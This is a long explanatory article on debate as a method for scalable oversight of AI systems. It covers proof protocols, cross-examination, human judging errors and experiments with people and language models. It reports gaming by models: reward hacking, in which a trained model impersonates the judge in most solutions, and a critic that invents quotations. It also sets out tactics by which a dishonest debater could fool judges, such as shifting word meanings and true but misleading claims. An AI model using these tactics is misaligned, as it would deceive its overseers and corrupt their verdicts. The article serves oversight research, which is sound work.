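3. She proves that the sampled first-stage questions are the ones the instructions ask. These depend on no earlier answers, so an ordinary proof is enough.

Each additional stage requires one more proof and one more sample. The checksums can also be long. With the length Chen and colleagues suggest and ε = 1%, the checksum of a list with a million entries is about 80% as long as the list. The judge's computer has to read it, though no person does.

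### How many questions people have to answer

If the judge can assume that Alice's computing power is limited, a hash tree can replace the checksums. It condenses the whole list into one hash, the kind that servers exchange in refereed delegation, and Alice can later reveal any entry with a short proof that it belongs to the list. She uses a protocol that Kilian published in 1992 to prove that she knows a list that matches the hash and leads to her verdict. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks people those questions.

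At ε = 1%, that is 200 questions. If more than 1% of Alice's answers are wrong, the chance that 200 random checks miss all of them is at most

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

The theorem guarantees only that a false claim survives at most half the time. By the same calculation, 690 checks reduce the chance of missing the wrong answers to about one in 1,000. For the complaints, those checks would take less than twelve hours of human work instead of eight years. A billion complaints would require the same number of checks.

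The table lists the protocols of Chen and colleagues. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ. The figures in those rows use σ = 10 and omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| Setting | Holds against | Questions to people or the database | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known at the start | Any Alice | σ/ε | 1,000 |
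| Robust, questions in d stages | Any Alice | σd/ε | 3,000 for d = 3 |
| Robust, with a hash tree | An Alice with limited computing power | 2/ε | 200 |
| Low-degree oracle | An Alice with limited computing power | 1 | 1 |

The first two protocols also need many rounds of messages, roughly in proportion to the longest chain of dependent steps in the computation, while the hash-tree protocol needs a fixed number.

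The last row covers a different setting, in which the computation may be fragile but the oracle's answers come from a polynomial of low degree. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers. She proves that the computation reaches her verdict with those questions and answers. The judge then picks a single random point and tests whether the second polynomial's value there matches the oracle's answer to the first polynomial's value. One question is enough because, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, a random point almost always exposes a false polynomial. A standard method turns any database into such a polynomial, but the judge needs its value at a point that matches no real entry, so somebody has to be able to calculate that value. Nobody has such a polynomial for human judgment. Chen and colleagues regard this protocol as a first step towards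 oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Mistakes by an honest Alice

The judge in these protocols rejects a claim after one wrong answer. In theory, an honest Alice never gives one, because she can consult the same oracle as the judge. In practice, she would have to predict what people would say about a million complaints. If she got 1% of them wrong, her verdict would still be right, because the computation is robust. But she would pass 200 checks only about 13% of the time, no more often than a liar who altered the same number of answers.

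A judge who tolerates a few errors could tell them apart by asking more questions. Suppose the judge asks 1,000 questions and rejects the claim if at least five of Alice's answers are wrong. If Alice mispredicts one answer in 1,000 on average, she fails about 0.4% of the time. If 1% of her answers are wrong on average, she passes about 3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a designer could make many tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works against careless mistakes, which are scattered across many questions, but a liar can concentrate her wrong answers on one question. If a chain has 1,024 steps that must all hold, and 99 people answer a question about each step, then 50 wrong answers about a single step, out of 101,376 in total, are enough to overturn the conclusion. The computation is robust only up to ε ≈ 0.05%,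 so the hash-tree protocol would need about 4,100 checks, four times the number of steps in the chain. Chen and colleagues leave open whether anyone can develop redundancy into a general theory.

### Robustness and block sensitivity

Robustness is a special case of the condition that Li and colleagues place on arguments, at least when a single rule combines all the answers. If there are ℓ answers and the rule is ε-robust, then overturning the verdict takes more than εℓ wrong answers. Give every answer a weight of 1/(εℓ). Any set of answers that could overturn the verdict then has a total weight of at least 1, as the definition of fractional block sensitivity requires, and all the weights together add up to

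ℓ × 1/(εℓ) = 1/ε.

The fractional block sensitivity is therefore at most 1/ε, or 100 when ε = 1%.

The reverse isn't true, because block sensitivity allows uneven weights. Suppose the report on the complaints also depends on whether the company's data are genuine. One wrong answer to that question would overturn the report, so the computation is no longer robust, and a random sample of 690 entries would almost always miss the error. If Alice says that 60% of the complaints are justified and that the data are genuine, the fractional block sensitivity is only 7, and Bob would pick the question about the data one time in seven.

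The two protocols also differ in what must be specified in advance. Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation before the proof begins, such as the rules for numbering complaints and choosing refund questions. In the other protocol, the parties agree in advance only on how to combine the answers to sub-claims, and Alice works out the sub-claims as the debate goes on. This suits a research project, where nobody can list all the questions beforehand. But a program that keeps a running count through a million answers may not split into a few sub-claims at a time, and Chen and colleagues' protocol can handle it if it is robust. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach is a special case of the other. The open problems Chen and colleagues list include handling tasks the judge has no description of and finding out which real supervision tasks are robust.

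In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only has to do a calculation and make a random draw. For a simple rule such as a vote, a short trusted program could do both, and the protocol would then also check one AI without an opponent.

### What a capable Bob still adds

Bob saves the most human work when he can tell which answer is wrong. In the contract example, Alice needed to give false answers about only five of the 1,000 clauses to reverse the verdict. Without Bob, a judge would have to ask the lawyer about roughly 600 randomly chosen clauses to have a 99% chance of finding one of the five, which would take about 100 hours. If Bob can predict the lawyer's answers, he can point to a false one, and the lawyer can check it in ten minutes.

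Bob is even more useful when the verdict depends on every answer, as with the million questions to the black box. If he can consult the box too, he finds the changed answer by redoing Alice's work. Barbara and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns proofs by a single party.

This advantage disappears if Bob can't redo the work and doesn't know where the error is. A random sample doesn't depend on his abilities or on whether he is trying. It can also back him up in debates where Alice writes out all her answers. The judge could let Bob point to an error first and, if he finds none, have people check a few hundred randomly chosen answers. With 690 checks, they would very probably find an error if more than 1% of the answers were wrong, even if Bob was lazy or colluding with Alice. If a smaller share of errors would overturn the verdict, the judge still has to rely on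 Bob.

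## What if the last step cannot be judged on its own?

Every debate of this kind relies on a person getting the last step right. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the idea behind such supervision as turning hard problems into easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". But a small question can still be hard. Someone who sees only one step may misread a word in it, lack a fact from another part of the argument, or make the same mistake as everyone else.

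### Words that change their meaning

An iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub that is full to the brim. Alice claims that if the air escapes, water will spill over. This is false, but she gives two reasons for it:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

Displacement is the volume of water an object pushes aside, and "the iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it.

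| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Reason 1 | Reason 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | False, because the ice takes up room that the air used to take up |
| The ice and the air | False, because the total stays the same | True |

Whichever meaning Alice chooses, one of her reasons is false, so she avoids choosing. If Bob disputes reason 1, she says she meant the ice alone, and if he disputes reason 2, she says she meant the ice and the air. The judge sees only the disputed reason and finds it correct either way. A false claim is certain to have a false part only if each part has a fixed meaning.

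Barnes and colleagues ran into this argument in their physics debates. Bob could try to explain the trick in the 250 characters he had, but such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge couldn't simply rule against vague wording, because an honest debater's short statements are vague too.

Their remedy is cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, Bob may ask a question of at most 200 characters about something Alice wrote earlier. A copy of Alice, restored to the moment just after she wrote that text, answers it. The copy doesn't know which reason Bob went on to dispute, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the dispute.

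Suppose Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, he disputes reason 2 and quotes the answer to the judge. If the copy says it includes the air, he disputes reason 1. The rules let him ask about ten times and show whichever answer he likes, so inconsistent answers don't help Alice. If her copies give each answer half the time, the chance that all ten match what she now says is about one in 1,000.

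The rule slightly disadvantages an honest Alice. If one copy in a hundred misunderstands the question, Bob will find an inconsistent answer in about 10% of debates. Alice may also refuse to give a clear answer. Bob can then rephrase the question and, if she keeps evading it, show the judge her replies. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

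Cross-examination also helps with computations whose memory is too large for the judge to read. If a memory state in the halving game is longer than the whole debate, Alice can only describe it loosely. Many exact states then fit her description, so Bob can't show which half is false. With cross-examination, he can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state. The copies' usual answers amount to a complete record, which Alice never has to write out. Bob leads the debate to a false step in that record, and the judge reads only the few bits that the step involves. If Alice gives a different value for one of those bits, Bob can quote the copy's answer to the judge.

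According to Barnes and colleagues, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob knows what Alice's copies would say. The researchers meet the second condition by making the two debaters copies of each other.

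Training such debaters may be difficult. Alice wants her copies to agree with each other without Bob being able to predict them, but Bob is a copy too. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, so the debaters' behaviour may never settle.

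### Why prover-estimator debate lacks this protection

In prover-estimator debate, a copy of Alice writes the last passage, which fixes its wording. But Bob can only state probabilities, so he can't ask what a word meant in a different sub-claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists this as an open problem and calls it gerrymandering.

The iceberg example shows the harm this does. Suppose the debate has one split. Both reasons must hold, so ρ is 2, the opening bonus is 1/4, the first round has a stake of 1/2, and the judge's answer has a stake of 1. Alice always says that Bob's numbers are too low, and the judge approves whichever reason comes up.

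| Bob on the conclusion | Bob on the two reasons | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly false | Exactly one is false, 50% each | 0.5 |
| Certainly false | Both certainly true | 0.5 |
| Certainly true | Both certainly true | 0.25 |

Bob does best to accept the false conclusion, and Alice then gets the same reward as she would for a true one. The soundness theorem still holds, because it treats the judge's answers as the truth about the last questions, and the judge would approve both reasons.

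People could judge every question in the argument and still miss the trick, because they would see each one separately. The hope in the sketch is that a future protocol will combine Bob's probabilities with cross-examination.

### Facts from elsewhere in the argument

Suppose a contract lets the supplier end the agreement with thirty days' notice. A lawyer who reads only that clause calls it fair. Another clause requires the customer to pay for three years in advance, with no refunds, which may also be fair if the supplier has to stay for three years. Together, the clauses let the supplier collect three years' payment, give thirty days' notice, and keep all the money.

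If the lawyer is instructed to judge each clause separately, both clauses pass. Debate then returns the same wrong verdict that following the instructions would have produced. The designer could have the lawyer judge pairs instead. 1,000 clauses form 499,500 pairs, so the debaters' work grows about 500 times, although the lawyer still reads only one pair. If three clauses can interact, there are about 166 million combinations.

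Alice can instead claim that no combination of clauses is unfair, and Bob can try to name one that is, just as he could name a better holiday destination than hers. The lawyer then needs to read only the clauses Bob names. This works only if Bob notices the unfair combination. Alice may also reply that another clause makes it fair, and each reply gives the lawyer more to read.

Two of Barnes and colleagues' rules limit how much the judge has to read. The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, and so treats anything both debaters accept as true. Bob can also use cross-examination to get agreement on a fact before he needs it. If he asks a copy of Alice whether any clause allows a refund and the copy says no, the lawyer doesn't have to search the other 998 clauses.

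These rules work when a few facts supply the missing context. But whether a contract favours one side overall may depend a little on every clause, in which case no short extract is enough to judge it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that debate may also fail on tasks that depend on correlated evidence, because nobody has a good way to combine it.

### True statements that mislead

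Alice is asked whether a drug is safe. She says that none of the 4,000 patients in its trial died of heart failure, that the trial lasted as long as regulators require, and that three hospitals ran it independently. All of this is true, but thirty of the patients died of strokes. If Bob may only dispute false statements, he cannot challenge Alice for leaving out those deaths.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues had the judge decide which debater gave "the most true, useful information", so Bob could win by mentioning the strokes. But this requires the judge to weigh one whole case against another, which narrowing the debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano kept the narrowing but had debaters argue about which of two answers is better, instead of whether a claim is true. Their second reason for the change was that truth can be unclear. For example, "The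 King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false when France has no king.

Under their rules, each round also includes the question of which overall answer is better, given everything said in that round. Bob can steer the debate to that question and argue that the stroke deaths matter more than Alice's three facts. The debaters can split this question further, like any other. The debate may still end in a judgement about importance, and honest people disagree more about that than about how many patients died.

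The order of speaking also matters. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could set out a misleading way of analysing the problem and then fill it in with true claims. An honest debater who only attacked those claims did worse than one who also presented a case. They therefore had both sides write their arguments at the same time. In the protocols of 2023 and later, only Alice builds an argument. Li and colleagues instead rely on the agreed rule for combining sub-claims to reject a misleading split. This works only if whoever wrote the rule foresaw that kind of omission.

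The safety case sketch has a similar gap. In its plan, an AI system writes research papers, and debaters then argue over questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims. Its authors concede that these debates might miss a paper whose statements are all true but subtly misleading. They would also hold debates about the system's individual actions while it prepares the paper, which they expect to help somewhat. Holland and colleagues point out that even a correct verdict does not settle everything a transcript conveys.

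### Skill that nobody can write down as steps

Barnes and colleagues dropped a physics question about a slinky (a toy coil spring). Videos clearly showed what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation. The debaters knew the right answer but had no steps to support it. The team decided that debate didn't have to work in such cases.

These cases may be common in the work that developers most want to supervise. The safety case sketch suggests that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, such as research taste, the sense of which projects are worth pursuing. A system might prefer one experiment to another because it resembles thousands of earlier successes. If Alice has to defend that preference step by step, she may have to invent reasons that played no part in it, and Bob can attack those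 reasons even if her preference is right.

Alice can sometimes defend her record instead of the step itself. Suppose she has chosen between two experiments 200 times and picked the better one 180 times. Each choice is a separate fact, so Bob can point to any entry he thinks is wrong, and the judge can check it. A record supports a new answer only if people know how the old cases turned out and the new case resembles them. Neither condition is met when the question is whether a research plan will make some future AI system safe.

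### Mistakes that everyone makes

Repetition helps when people's mistakes are random. If each person has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of 101 people will be right more than 99.99% of the time, but if that chance is only 30%, the majority will be wrong just as often. The Lipschitz condition doesn't help in the second case either, because it only stops small errors from growing.

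There are questions that most people get wrong. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Many people say that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill. The answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people test positive along with the one who is ill. If the debate ends at "a positive result means the patient is almost certainly ill", Alice will probably win. If Bob can take the dispute one step further, to how many of the 1,000 test positive, people will answer correctly.

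Bob can get around this only if he knows that people go wrong at that point and has a better question to ask. Sometimes there may be no better question, because people's judgement is biased on the whole subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of supervision. Training can make this worse because, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A trained Alice would look for the questions that people get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence about the ones she would choose.

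"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" describes good human judgement as likely to be one of the hardest parts of its argument to secure. Developers could test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, they could look for biases that psychologists have already described. They could also let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, though this would leave some disputes unsettled. None of these methods would address a bias that nobody has noticed.

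### Letting Bob overrule some of the answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) proposes a rule for handling human errors when no one knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions they might face. Bob may mark at most that share of the questions, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any other.

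If Alice's false claim relies on something people would wrongly approve, an honest Bob marks the questions they would get wrong and corrects the answers. A dishonest Bob can mark other questions and falsify their answers, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives this. With unlimited debaters, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that stays correct no matter how a share ε of the answers is changed.

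A list of marked questions could be far too long to write down, so Hilton and Irving use the cross-examination trick. Once the debate question is known, they save a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever the debate reaches a question for a person, they ask a fresh copy of Cliff whether to mark it. To check that Cliff doesn't mark too many, they ask it about a random sample of questions, which takes no human time. Hilton and Irving admit that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, and that it is unclear what the rule guarantees when debaters have limited computing power.

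The rule can let a dishonest Bob defeat ordinary arguments even when their conclusions are true. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob may mark 1,000 of them. In the drug example, eight of twelve studies support a true conclusion, and two wrong answers would overturn it. Bob marks two of the eight, says both studies are flawed, and wins. He could do the same to any argument with fewer than 1,000 questions for people. Chen and colleagues' robust computations avoid this problem because they allow a share ε of the answers *in the argument* to be wrong. With twelve studies and ε = 0.1%, that means none.

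A commenter under the post made the objection with a different example. In it, human judgement is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on that program, so Bob can mark them all, and Alice can win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle.

How much damage Bob can do depends on which questions count towards his share. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally face from those trained debaters bring to the judge, and warn that the two may be very different. Counting the debaters' questions instead doesn't fix the drug example if the share covers all debates together, because two questions are still a tiny part of the total. If it covered only the twelve questions in the current debate, Bob could mark none of them at ε = 0.1%. But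 that would assume people are almost never wrong about questions Alice has chosen, and she may have chosen them because people get them wrong.

Making Bob mark his questions *before* he learns the topic of the debate looks more promising. A dishonest Bob could then no longer target a particular argument, and an honest Bob who knew where people go wrong would still mark the same questions. But the honest Bob would need to know this for every subject at once, which is even more than Hilton and Irving ask of Cliff.

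Someone also has to choose ε. Another question under the post was how to measure it without known right answers to compare with people's. One reply was that teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers, which gives a rough estimate. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method finds the largest error rate at which the system is still useful, but people's real error rate may be higher.

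## What happened when people and models actually debated?

Only experiments can show whether people judge a step correctly and whether a debater can find the step that is wrong. Researchers have run debates since 2018, but nearly always in a looser form than the theorems describe, in which two debaters argue freely for opposite answers and the judge reads the whole exchange before choosing between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, point out that the original proposal was stricter, because its judge checks only one component of the argument. Free-form debates still help test the assumptions that a capable opponent exposes errors and that judges recognise a good objection. They can't show whether a dispute over a long argument ends at its false step, and very few experiments have narrowed a dispute.

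### One pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues ran the first such game in 2018, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit that the judge can't see. Each says which digit it is, and then they take turns revealing pixels from the handwriting until the judge has six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can pick misleading ones. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy.

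One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search program, not a trained model, chose their moves. For each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score the outcomes. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the debates, whereas the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random.

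Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. In a second version, the liar named no digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest debater then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These results are fairer to compare with 59.4% and 48.2%, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both cases. The commitment works like Alice's midpoints in the halving game.

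The committed liar succeeded mostly on a few pairs of digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Whether a lie can be refuted depends partly on what evidence the rules allow. An 8 has strokes where a 5 is blank, but debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater couldn't show the blank area.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate, and this game is closer to real narrowing. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. They argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel per debate. Suppose Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and she reveals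 it. If she lies about a colour, Bob can reveal the pixel himself, so he concedes the point if he stays quiet. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once players knew the game, but they played informally and published no counts.

In that game, both players can see exactly where a lie is, and checking a colour takes no expertise. The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 lacked both advantages and ended in obfuscated arguments.

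There are few tests of the later protocols. Guan and Hou's agents played the prover-estimator game and settled on degenerate strategies. There appears to be no published trial in which people or language models used the 2023 protocols or Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol to settle a long argument. Li and colleagues describe the main experiments with language models only as "setups inspired by theoretical debate protocols".

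### When the judge can't read the story

To test whether a weak judge can supervise strong debaters, researchers need debaters who are stronger than the judge. Until recently, models were reliably better than people at only a few tasks, so researchers gave the debaters an advantage by letting them read a text that the judge couldn't. Researchers call this setup information asymmetry.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 6,300 words and punctuation marks. They kept only questions that careful readers answered correctly and most hurried readers got wrong. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and received a small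 penalty for each extra round.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer from two options.

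| Study | Debaters | Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human debates revealed only about 3.5% of the story on average, yet judges' accuracy came within nine points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023, repeating quotations and seldom answering its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

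Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that judges got wrong and labelled the causes of each error, often more than one per debate. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie. The first is a failure to find the decisive point, which the theory assumes Bob will always find, and the other two are failures of judgement. Judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

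Khan and colleagues also tested more persuasive debaters. They had a model write up to sixteen versions of each argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story, picked the most convincing one. This made the judge more accurate, because arguments for the right answer improved more than arguments for the wrong one. Making advisers more persuasive had the opposite effect on accuracy. These results are the best direct evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a debater can refute the lie with a quotation.

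Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to notice. Their debaters had also been through training that favours honesty, so they may have been worse at lying than a deceptive system would be.

### When the judge can see the whole task

A quotation gives the judge a missing fact. If the judge already has the full problem, the debaters can offer only reasoning, which the judge must be able to follow. Bad reasoning may also lead the judge to abandon a right answer.

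In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks. Three involved a text hidden from the judge, and the other six covered mathematics and coding, logic, general knowledge and pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the debating, and four models of varying strength judged. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser across the tasks. The comparison with judges who answered unaided depended on whether the task had a hidden text. When it did, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better still when they read the text themselves.

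On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small but statistically significant improvement in accuracy. The gain for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate unaided, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, which is some evidence against any theory in which each round helps the judge.

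The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because the rules make it defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the adviser or debater argued for the answer it considered correct. Judges caught wrong answers much more often in debate than with a single adviser, but did slightly worse when the answer was right. Catching wrong answers probably matters more for training, since a model learns mistakes when it is rewarded for them.

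Debate has worked better with newer models in some cases, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates those cases from the rest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Alice proposes a solution, and Bob comments on it, agreeing or disagreeing. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks, which a computer can mark, were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids. The comparison is again with Alice arguing alone.

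The gain in the table is measured in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly.

| Task | Alice and Bob | Judge | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Gain from Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
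| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Whether Bob was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones predicted whether he helped. A larger gap in ability doesn't explain the gains, because the debaters in the first two rows lead the judge by almost the same margin, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but Bob helps in only one. (The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.) In the three pairings where Bob was better at telling solutions apart, judges also checked his objections. In the other two, they treated his objection as testimony to summarise and checked the solution far less often than when he was absent. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say.

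The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. Bob's useful comments were concrete, such as an input on which a program fails, so the judge could test them without understanding everything else. This is about as close as free-form debate comes to pointing to an error. Removing the later rounds changed nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from one good objection. The judge could still see the whole solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a person could safely leave most of it unread.

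### People who start with the wrong belief

Belief bias is harder to test with invented stories, because nobody has prior opinions about them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten real scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The researchers grouped the judges so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was only about exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

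Before the debate, people chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time, and afterwards 57.6%. A single adviser didn't help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate moved people away from false beliefs, but left them only 7.6 percentage points more accurate than guessing. Michael's and Khan's judges did much better with stories they had no opinions about and quotations they could trust. The questions also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to belief alone.

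A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carries over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but their figures don't support this. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0, so the data give no reason to rule out chance.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for significance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. In groups of copies of one model, a lone correct judge abandoned the right answer more often than a lone incorrect judge adopted it, even when the correct judge had been more confident. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed. Copies of one model would therefore be a poor substitute for the independent votes the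 theory uses to reduce random error.

### Rewarding models for winning

The experiments described so far all asked existing models to debate, but the theorems concern systems that have learned to win, which may behave quite differently. In an early attempt to train debaters, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) had a model play against itself on the science-fiction questions. Carro and colleagues report that this training improved judge accuracy.

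The largest test with training came in August 2026, again from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model learns to play both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique of at most 150 words. The judge then gives eight verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six favour her, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

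For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob. She soon learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her answers got worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

With Bob present, the impersonation didn't appear, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came directly from an answer key. Bob recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on a weak judge, or about 45%. Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't see the peak and stop there.

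The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also rests on only four training runs with Bob and three without.

Word limits on Bob were essential. In early trials without them, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Even with the limit, Bob learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles rarely won a majority of verdicts.

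A second experiment weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a reply made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy without a reply under the stronger judge. Extra rounds brought no gain in the untrained debates of 2024 or in Elasky's, probably because a reply helps more once Bob has learned to bluff.

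Other teams have had less success. In 2026 Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a smaller model, in which Alice became more accurate but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems, so its developers had to weaken it by shortening its reasoning. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating several critiques and keeping the most successful. Having a critic helped, but making the critic better at winning added little.

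A related method has already been used in large-scale training. Li and colleagues note a debate-like step in the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025: one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Like Alice's reply, the second critic guards against invented faults, which a model rewarded for finding faults has a reason to produce. But the second critic still has to judge each objection well, and nothing in the exchange guarantees that the first critic finds the wrong step.

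### What the theorems take for granted about training

A theorem about debate describes what happens when both sides play well. To conclude that a trained system is honest, a developer also has to assume that training produces debaters that play well. Elasky and colleagues summarise the 2025 alignment safety case sketch as needing a trustworthy reward from debate and further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. The debaters must also not cooperate against the judge.

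Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would converge, meaning that training would settle on something close to best play, as it had in Go. The DeepMind team checked this by playing versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training against each other. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycle of forgetting and relearning.

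That is a good sign, but the players can settle down without playing well. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob directly for saying whether Alice's solution was correct, and he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So the debate doesn't bring out all of his ability, perhaps because the judge's verdicts are too hard to change or too noisy. He would have less persuading to do in a protocol that ended at one checkable step.

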